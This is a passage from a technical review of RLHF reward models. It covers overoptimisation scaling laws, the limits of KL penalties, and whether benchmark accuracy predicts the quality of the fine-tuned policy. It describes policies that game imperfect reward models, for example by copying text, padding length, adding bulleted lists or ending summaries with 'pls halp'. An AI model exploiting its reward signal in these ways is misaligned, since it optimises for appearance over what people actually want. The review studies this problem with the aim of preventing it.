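The number of labels sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt, and the labels provide no information about any others. The best of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s is at most about s√(2 log n) above the mean. With n = 2pM, the labels can therefore support a gain of at most about s√(2 log(2pM)), however far the policy drifts.

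The researchers also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. Their construction picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals the full ranking of those responses. The same growth holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, though it may require more labels.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

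The researchers tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each model, they found the N that gave the highest gold score and recorded that peak. They then fitted four curves to the peaks, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Peak gold score grows in line with | R², smallest reward model, best-of-N |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
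| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes less well between the two best-fitting curves, log M and √(log M). A statistical test found no difference between them for the smallest reward model, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

Whether the peak follows √(log M) or log M makes little practical difference over this range. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000 comparisons under √(log M) and by about 13,000 under log M. A further tenfold increase, to 3 million comparisons, would add roughly 30% or 37% of that improvement, respectively.

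A third of the noisy labels contradicted the gold score, whereas the trained human labellers of 2020 were wrong on perhaps 17% of pairs. The curve still fitted well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. It also fitted when the researchers replaced best-of-N with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the 8,192 responses.

The fit does not depend on exactly normal rewards either. On four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores were skewed, with fewer very high-scoring responses than a normal distribution would have.

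#### What it changes

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe how the true score rises and falls for one reward model. The 2026 law describes how high that peak can go as the number of labels grows. For best-of-N, the peak score a²/4b equals a/2 times the distance d at the peak. If a stays constant and the peak score grows with √(log M), then d at the peak must also grow with √(log M), and the number of nats there grows with log M. This matches Aouad and colleagues' advice to let K grow in step with log(pM), although Gao and colleagues' results don't establish that a stays constant.

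Under this rule, each extra nat of optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many labels. For best-of-N, N can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, so going from the best of 64 to the best of 2,048 requires 32 times as many. The rule doesn't give an absolute number of labels, because nobody knows p for a real task.

It also shouldn't be applied directly to PPO. Even with p = 1, the 64,832 comparisons from 2020 would support only about 12 nats, yet the smaller final policy drifted 18 nats and labellers still preferred its summaries to the references. Much of PPO's drift comes from changes that don't affect the reward, so a distance in nats overstates how hard it has optimised.

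The theory explains why the average true reward has an upper limit, but not why it falls when a policy is optimised harder against a real reward model. The proof that the limit is reachable uses a reward model that gives the best possible estimate of each true reward from the labels, and optimising harder against such a model never lowers the average true reward. With real reward models, the average falls because they give unfamiliar texts scores that the labels don't justify.

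The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of labels. A developer who spread 600 labels over 600 prompts might do considerably better than one who put 300 on each of two.

The 2022 threshold of 2,000 comparisons is also probably not a general minimum, since the fit was good from 600 comparisons upwards. The newer reward models started from much stronger networks, which may need fewer labels. The 2019 team had likewise found 2,500 human choices enough for cheerful text.

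### How far to trust a simulated labeller

A gold reward model always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and it avoids human labellers' shortcuts, such as picking the copied sentence. It can label hundreds of thousands of pairs and then score every output of every policy. This consistency and scale make it possible to fit formulas, but the experiments leave out one way that optimisation goes wrong, in which the policy learns to exploit labellers' shortcuts.

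Gao and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between a reward model and its labels from the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their experiments measure the first, but no simulation of this kind can detect the second. If a gold reward model had rewarded copying, as the 2019 labellers apparently did, a policy that copied everything would have looked like a complete success.

The gold and trained reward models may also share errors. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 design for both, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason why their results might not transfer. If both models overvalue length, longer answers raise both scores, and the gold score doesn't reveal the damage. Aouad and colleagues built their reward models from a different model family than the gold model, which should reduce this problem but wouldn't remove biases common to many base models.

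Human judges avoid this circularity, but the evidence from them is limited, consisting mainly of curves for one summarisation task, with relatively few policies and noisy judgements. These curves do establish that over-optimisation happens, since labelling noise can't explain a policy that ends its summaries with "pls halp". They aren't enough to choose between √(log M) and log M, or to determine at how many nats another project should stop. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

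### Remedies

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so it worked like stopping the training early. It also raised the reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between that score and the gold score. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

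Stopping early is still useful if the developer knows when to stop. The reward model's score keeps rising, so the developer can't use it to choose that point, and someone has to judge samples from the policy during training.

The KL penalty also has a theoretical limit. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the penalty can work well if large errors in the reward model are rare enough, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. Suppose the starting model would write a certain useless text with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points too high. A policy that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average reward by 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.9 nats. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee safety,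 although PPO may never find such a policy, so training will not necessarily fail.

Correcting for length still leaves a policy other features to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the trade-off between drift and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Larger reward models have the best experimental support, because Gao and colleagues measured their benefit directly across a thousandfold range of sizes. But size doesn't remove every flaw. In the 2020 tests, the larger reward model was more prone to scoring errors when a title was doubled.

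Fresh labels are the most natural remedy for errors on unfamiliar texts. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. Each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and adding up the rounds gives

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The rounds therefore add b·d·log k to the gold score. In the earlier example, with a = 0.6, b = 0.2 and a distance of 55 nats, four rounds would raise the gold score from about 1.5 to 3.5. The rounds do not reduce the ordinary random error that lowers a.

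This result is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. The first assumption is doubtful with human labellers, who agree less often about a finished policy's summaries than about the baseline's. The formula also implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added, so it must fail at some point, as the researchers acknowledge. If each round needs a full training set, four rounds need four times as many labels as one.

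A gold reward model would make a fair test relatively cheap. One could train one reward model on 100,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs and another on 100,000 comparisons collected over four rounds of policy training, then compare the gold scores of the two resulting policies at the same distance from the starting model.

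## Comparisons across reward models: does accuracy predict the fine-tuned policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, because fine-tuning a policy and having people judge it is slow and expensive. To test whether accuracy predicts the quality of the fine-tuned policy, researchers fine-tune copies of the same policy, each against a different reward model, and correlate the reward models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies.

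A high correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality means that the more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies in that set-up. It doesn't prove that making a reward model more accurate would improve the policy, because accurate reward models often also have more parameters or better base models. The correlation can also be low even when accuracy matters. If every reward model is between 73% and 76% accurate, chance differences between training runs can easily hide the effect of accuracy. The result can also depend on the prompts, the training algorithm and the judge of the finished policies, which is often a language model with biases.

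### RewardBench and its successor

RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some rejected responses contain deliberate faults, such as a bug in a program. These faults may be quite different from a policy's own mistakes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among nine strong reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

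Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder replacement for RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned theirs to the original.

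One part of the new benchmark tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as the order of the scores, using questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers. Otherwise, training might teach the policy to prefer "red" to "green" more strongly than it teaches it to avoid wrong answers.

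### The same score against best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. An 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and other skills, and each reward model selected one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar trend for its own benchmark, using a 13-billion-parameter policy on mathematics and code.

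PPO gave a different result. The researchers trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average from 54.1 to roughly 60, and only those with lower benchmark scores did clearly worse. The benchmark could therefore identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best checkpoint from training under several settings. This may hide some differences, because a reward model that soon starts making the policy worse is still judged by the policy's best checkpoint.

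Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. They had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. The two differ only in how they were fine-tuned from the same Llama base model, so a fairly small mismatch seems to have mattered. Changing the KL coefficient didn't remove this effect. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on one collection of prompts and PPO used another. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy's model, rather than download the finished reward model.

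Training can still work when the reward model and the policy come from different developers. Amazon's Rufus-Air team used a reward model from the Qwen family to train another developer's model, and that model's creative writing improved.

### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, even if the reward model ranks every output correctly.

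A simplified policy makes the argument easy to follow. It has one adjustable number θᵢ for each possible output and turns these numbers into probabilities πᵢ with a softmax. If r̄ is the policy's average reward and there is no KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

∂r̄/∂θᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

Training makes an output more probable if its reward is above average, and the further above average the reward is, the faster the probability rises. Suppose the policy writes three summaries of a Reddit post, and two reward models rank them correctly as A, B, C.

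| Summary | Probability | Score, wide gaps | Gradient, wide gaps | Score, narrow gaps | Gradient, narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.220 | 0.10 | +0.022 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0 | +0.050 | 0.00 | +0.005 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.270 | −0.10 | −0.027 |

Both reward models are 100% accurate on these summaries. After one update that adds each gradient to its θ, the policy writes the best summary 24.8% of the time when trained with the reward model that has wide gaps, and 20.5% of the time with the one that has narrow gaps.

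Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own outputs are spread. Here it is 0.49 for the wide gaps and 0.0049 for the narrow ones. It limits the size of the gradient, because a probability squared is never larger than the probability itself:

√(Σ πᵢ² (rᵢ − r̄)²) ≤ √(Σ πᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

The left side is the length of the gradient and the right side is the standard deviation of the rewards. A similar limit applies to real language models, even though they share their parameters among all outputs.

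Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow fast, because the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The hundredfold difference in variance in the example raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6.

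Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model. A policy can also learn quickly from a very inaccurate one. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent summary far above the rest and puts all the others in the wrong order. It gets nearly every pair wrong, yet the policy quickly learns to write the excellent summary if it already writes it occasionally. The proof of this second result covers only the simplified kind of policy.

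The variance of the rewards also depends on the policy that generates the summaries. A reward model might separate good summaries from excellent ones but give all poor summaries about the same score. A strong policy trained with it would improve quickly and a weak one slowly, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

Multiplying the scores by ten would turn the narrow gaps into the wide ones, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A common scale doesn't help if a reward model gives widely spread scores to texts the policy rarely writes and similar scores to the texts it usually writes. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, so both reward models in the example would produce the same gradient. Dividing by a small spread also magnifies any errors the reward model makes among nearly equal texts.

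### Testing the argument on trained reward models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold standard and trained five others on its choices. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had response pairs written by the policy. The other prompts had pairs written by other models, taken from a public dataset. A sixth reward model ranked responses as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together.

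| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the dataset's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model was used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. After one pass through the prompts, the policy's gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own pairs and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's pairs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

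The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own pairs comes from the artificial sixth model, the squeezed one. The published rank correlations fit only one ranking of the fine-tuned policies, with the 50% model's policy first, followed by those of the 75%, 100%, 25%, squeezed and 0% models. Without the squeezed model, the rank correlation with this ranking is 0.6 for both variance and accuracy on the policy's own pairs, and −0.3 for accuracy on the dataset's pairs. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but among ordinary reward models the choice of test pairs seems to have mattered more than the choice between accuracy and variance.

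Variance mainly affects how fast the policy improves. In roughly the first two passes, training with some of the learned reward models raised the gold score faster than training directly on the gold model's reward. With longer training, those policies levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting model.

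A second experiment paired four public reward models with several policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, was the one whose scores varied most for every policy. Training raised its score more than the other reward models' scores, but the gold score did not improve to the same extent.

### The evidence for moderate accuracy

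Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained separate reward models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and saved each at different points in training. They then used the saved models in PPO to train small policies that answer factual questions. For each quality and each of the three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

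The most accurate reward models were right only about 69% to 77% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about high accuracy. The judges of the finished policies were also reward models, with accuracies between 70% and 78%. By chance alone, the best policy could often come from a reward model of middling accuracy. If 20 reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy in only one experiment out of 20, on average. The claim would be stronger if average policy quality over repeated runs fell steadily as accuracy rose.

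Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models make the policy overfit. Reward variance is another possible explanation, but it fits only some of the results. The reward model that trained the best policy gave rewards that varied more than the most accurate model's for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality.

### When the most accurate judge trains a worse writer

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on LitBench, the collection of story pairs with Reddit votes, and used this judge as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges on its labels for other story pairs, in one of two ways. "Answer-only" judges were trained with supervised learning to name the better story immediately, while "thinking"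 judges were trained with reinforcement learning to reason first.

The researchers trained policies with an online form of direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and training raises the probability of that story relative to the other. Training uses only the judge's choice, so the judge doesn't need to give a score.

Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge, and in five of them the lead was larger than random variation in the matches would explain. In a separate experiment, a thinking judge saved partway through training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the final version, with 82.3% accuracy.

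Reward variance can't explain this reversal, because this kind of training doesn't use the size of score gaps. The thinking judges' reasoning may become less reliable on stories unlike their training examples. Or the gold judge may score policies trained with answer-only judges higher because it is also an answer-only model from the same family.

A small check with a different language model supports the second explanation. In two settings with 4-billion-parameter policies, the gold ratings, read on the usual Elo scale, imply that the answer-only policy's stories should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons. The other model preferred them in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). In the first setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line, and a judge that sees only two stories at a time can't detect such repetition. Raychev and colleagues call this check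 inconclusive and warn that their main result depends on the gold judge.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The reasons that generative reward models write can also be used to test these models. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

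The researchers then checked how often a judge chose the correct response but gave a reason that missed the real difference between the responses. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

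| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Across the reward models in the study, the quality of the fine-tuned policy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the reward model's accuracy, but 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of pairs where the reward model's verdict and reason were both right.

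Much of this contrast seems to come from the one collapsed policy. Lai and colleagues print the average test results of six other policies, and the correlations calculated from these are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking reasons still improves the prediction, but accuracy looks much more useful than the published correlations suggest. With only six policies, both sets of figures are rough.

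The stricter measure also depends on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, although the researchers validated its decisions against human annotators. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons among the models tested, which is unsurprising because its reasons were compared with its own references. A written reason may also differ from whatever produced the verdict.

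The training experiments give more direct evidence. When the researchers rewarded a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required a matching reason, this share fell to 29.2%. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the judge rewarded only for verdicts, and 61.7 with the judge also rewarded for reasons. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy scored 57.6 and 59.7 respectively. An untrained judge of the same size produced a policy that scored 58.1, so rewarding only correct verdicts may have made the smaller judge slightly worse for training the policy.

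These averages combine gains in conversation with losses elsewhere. With the 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts, the policy's score on one set of competition mathematics fell from 67.6 to 58.3. By contrast, *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in NVIDIA's training, RLHF before the other reinforcement learning stages improved reasoning by making responses better and less wordy. How reward models rank by the policies they produce can therefore depend on which skills the final tests cover.

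### Where accuracy does predict

Accuracy is most clearly the right measure for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly always picks the best of the N samples. This helps explain why benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

Frick and colleagues provide the best evidence from fine-tuning, because people judged the policies. An 8-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored them. For each reward model, the top-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and another chosen at random became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the policy on each reward model's pairs with ordinary DPO. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes.

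| Reward model | Parameters | Rating of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7 billion | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8 billion | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 1189 |
| None (the policy before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 1173 |
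| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20 billion | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340 billion | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. Based on these ratings, the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons.

Accuracy on pairs with human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers counted mainly the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst, plausibly because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no relation to the ratings, probably because training depends on choices between individual responses.

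With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The votes used to test accuracy also came from Chatbot Arena, so the same kind of people supplied both those votes and the final ratings. Frick and several colleagues had helped build the two Athene models, which came first and second. This method uses only the order of the scores, so it couldn't have revealed a problem with narrow gaps between them. The researchers caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model.

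### Which pairs to test on

During policy training, a reward model scores only the policy's outputs, so its accuracy on those outputs should matter most. Razin and colleagues replaced all the dataset's training pairs with pairs from the policy, which made the reward model more accurate on the policy's pairs but less accurate on the dataset's. The reward model that was most accurate on the dataset's pairs improved the policy least, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would have chosen it.

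Because the policy changes as it trains, a developer can sample outputs at several stages of a trial run, have people compare them, and measure the reward model's accuracy at each stage. The developer can also measure the spread of the reward model's scores on the same outputs without collecting more labels.

The people who choose the better responses in the test should also resemble those who will judge the policy. This may be why Chatbot Arena votes predicted ratings there so well, even though the test responses came from 20 other chatbots.

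### How large the reward model should be

Larger reward models tend to do better when the training recipe stays the same. Malik and colleagues found this for benchmark scores. In the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a policy with 4 billion parameters kept improving as its answer-only judge grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

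Size is a poor guide to a reward model's quality when training recipes differ. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, did not improve the policy, while one with 7 billion did. The reward model with the highest score on RewardBench 2 in 2025 had 8 billion parameters and beat several with about 70 billion. Amazon's team used another 8-billion-parameter model from the same series to train a much larger policy. A small reward model also saves compute, because the reward model has to score every output during training.

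### What is missing for summaries

Most of these experiments concern chat, reasoning and question answering, and none fine-tuned a summariser. The 2020 summarisation project did, but it paired larger reward models with larger policies, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Narrow gaps could be a particular problem for short summaries, which have less room to differ in quality. In 2020, labellers agreed less often about the finished policy's summaries than about the supervised baseline's. If all pairs were equally hard, the agreement rates would correspond to true score gaps of about 1.5 for the larger baseline and 1.0 for the policy. The score variance would then have fallen by more than half during training, and the policy would have learned more slowly towards the end, even with an accurate reward model.

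Researchers could test this question directly by training reward models on the published comparisons from 2020, using several base models and different amounts of data. They could measure each reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on summaries from a single policy, then fine-tune that policy with each reward model at least twice. Trained labellers could then compare the resulting policies' summaries.
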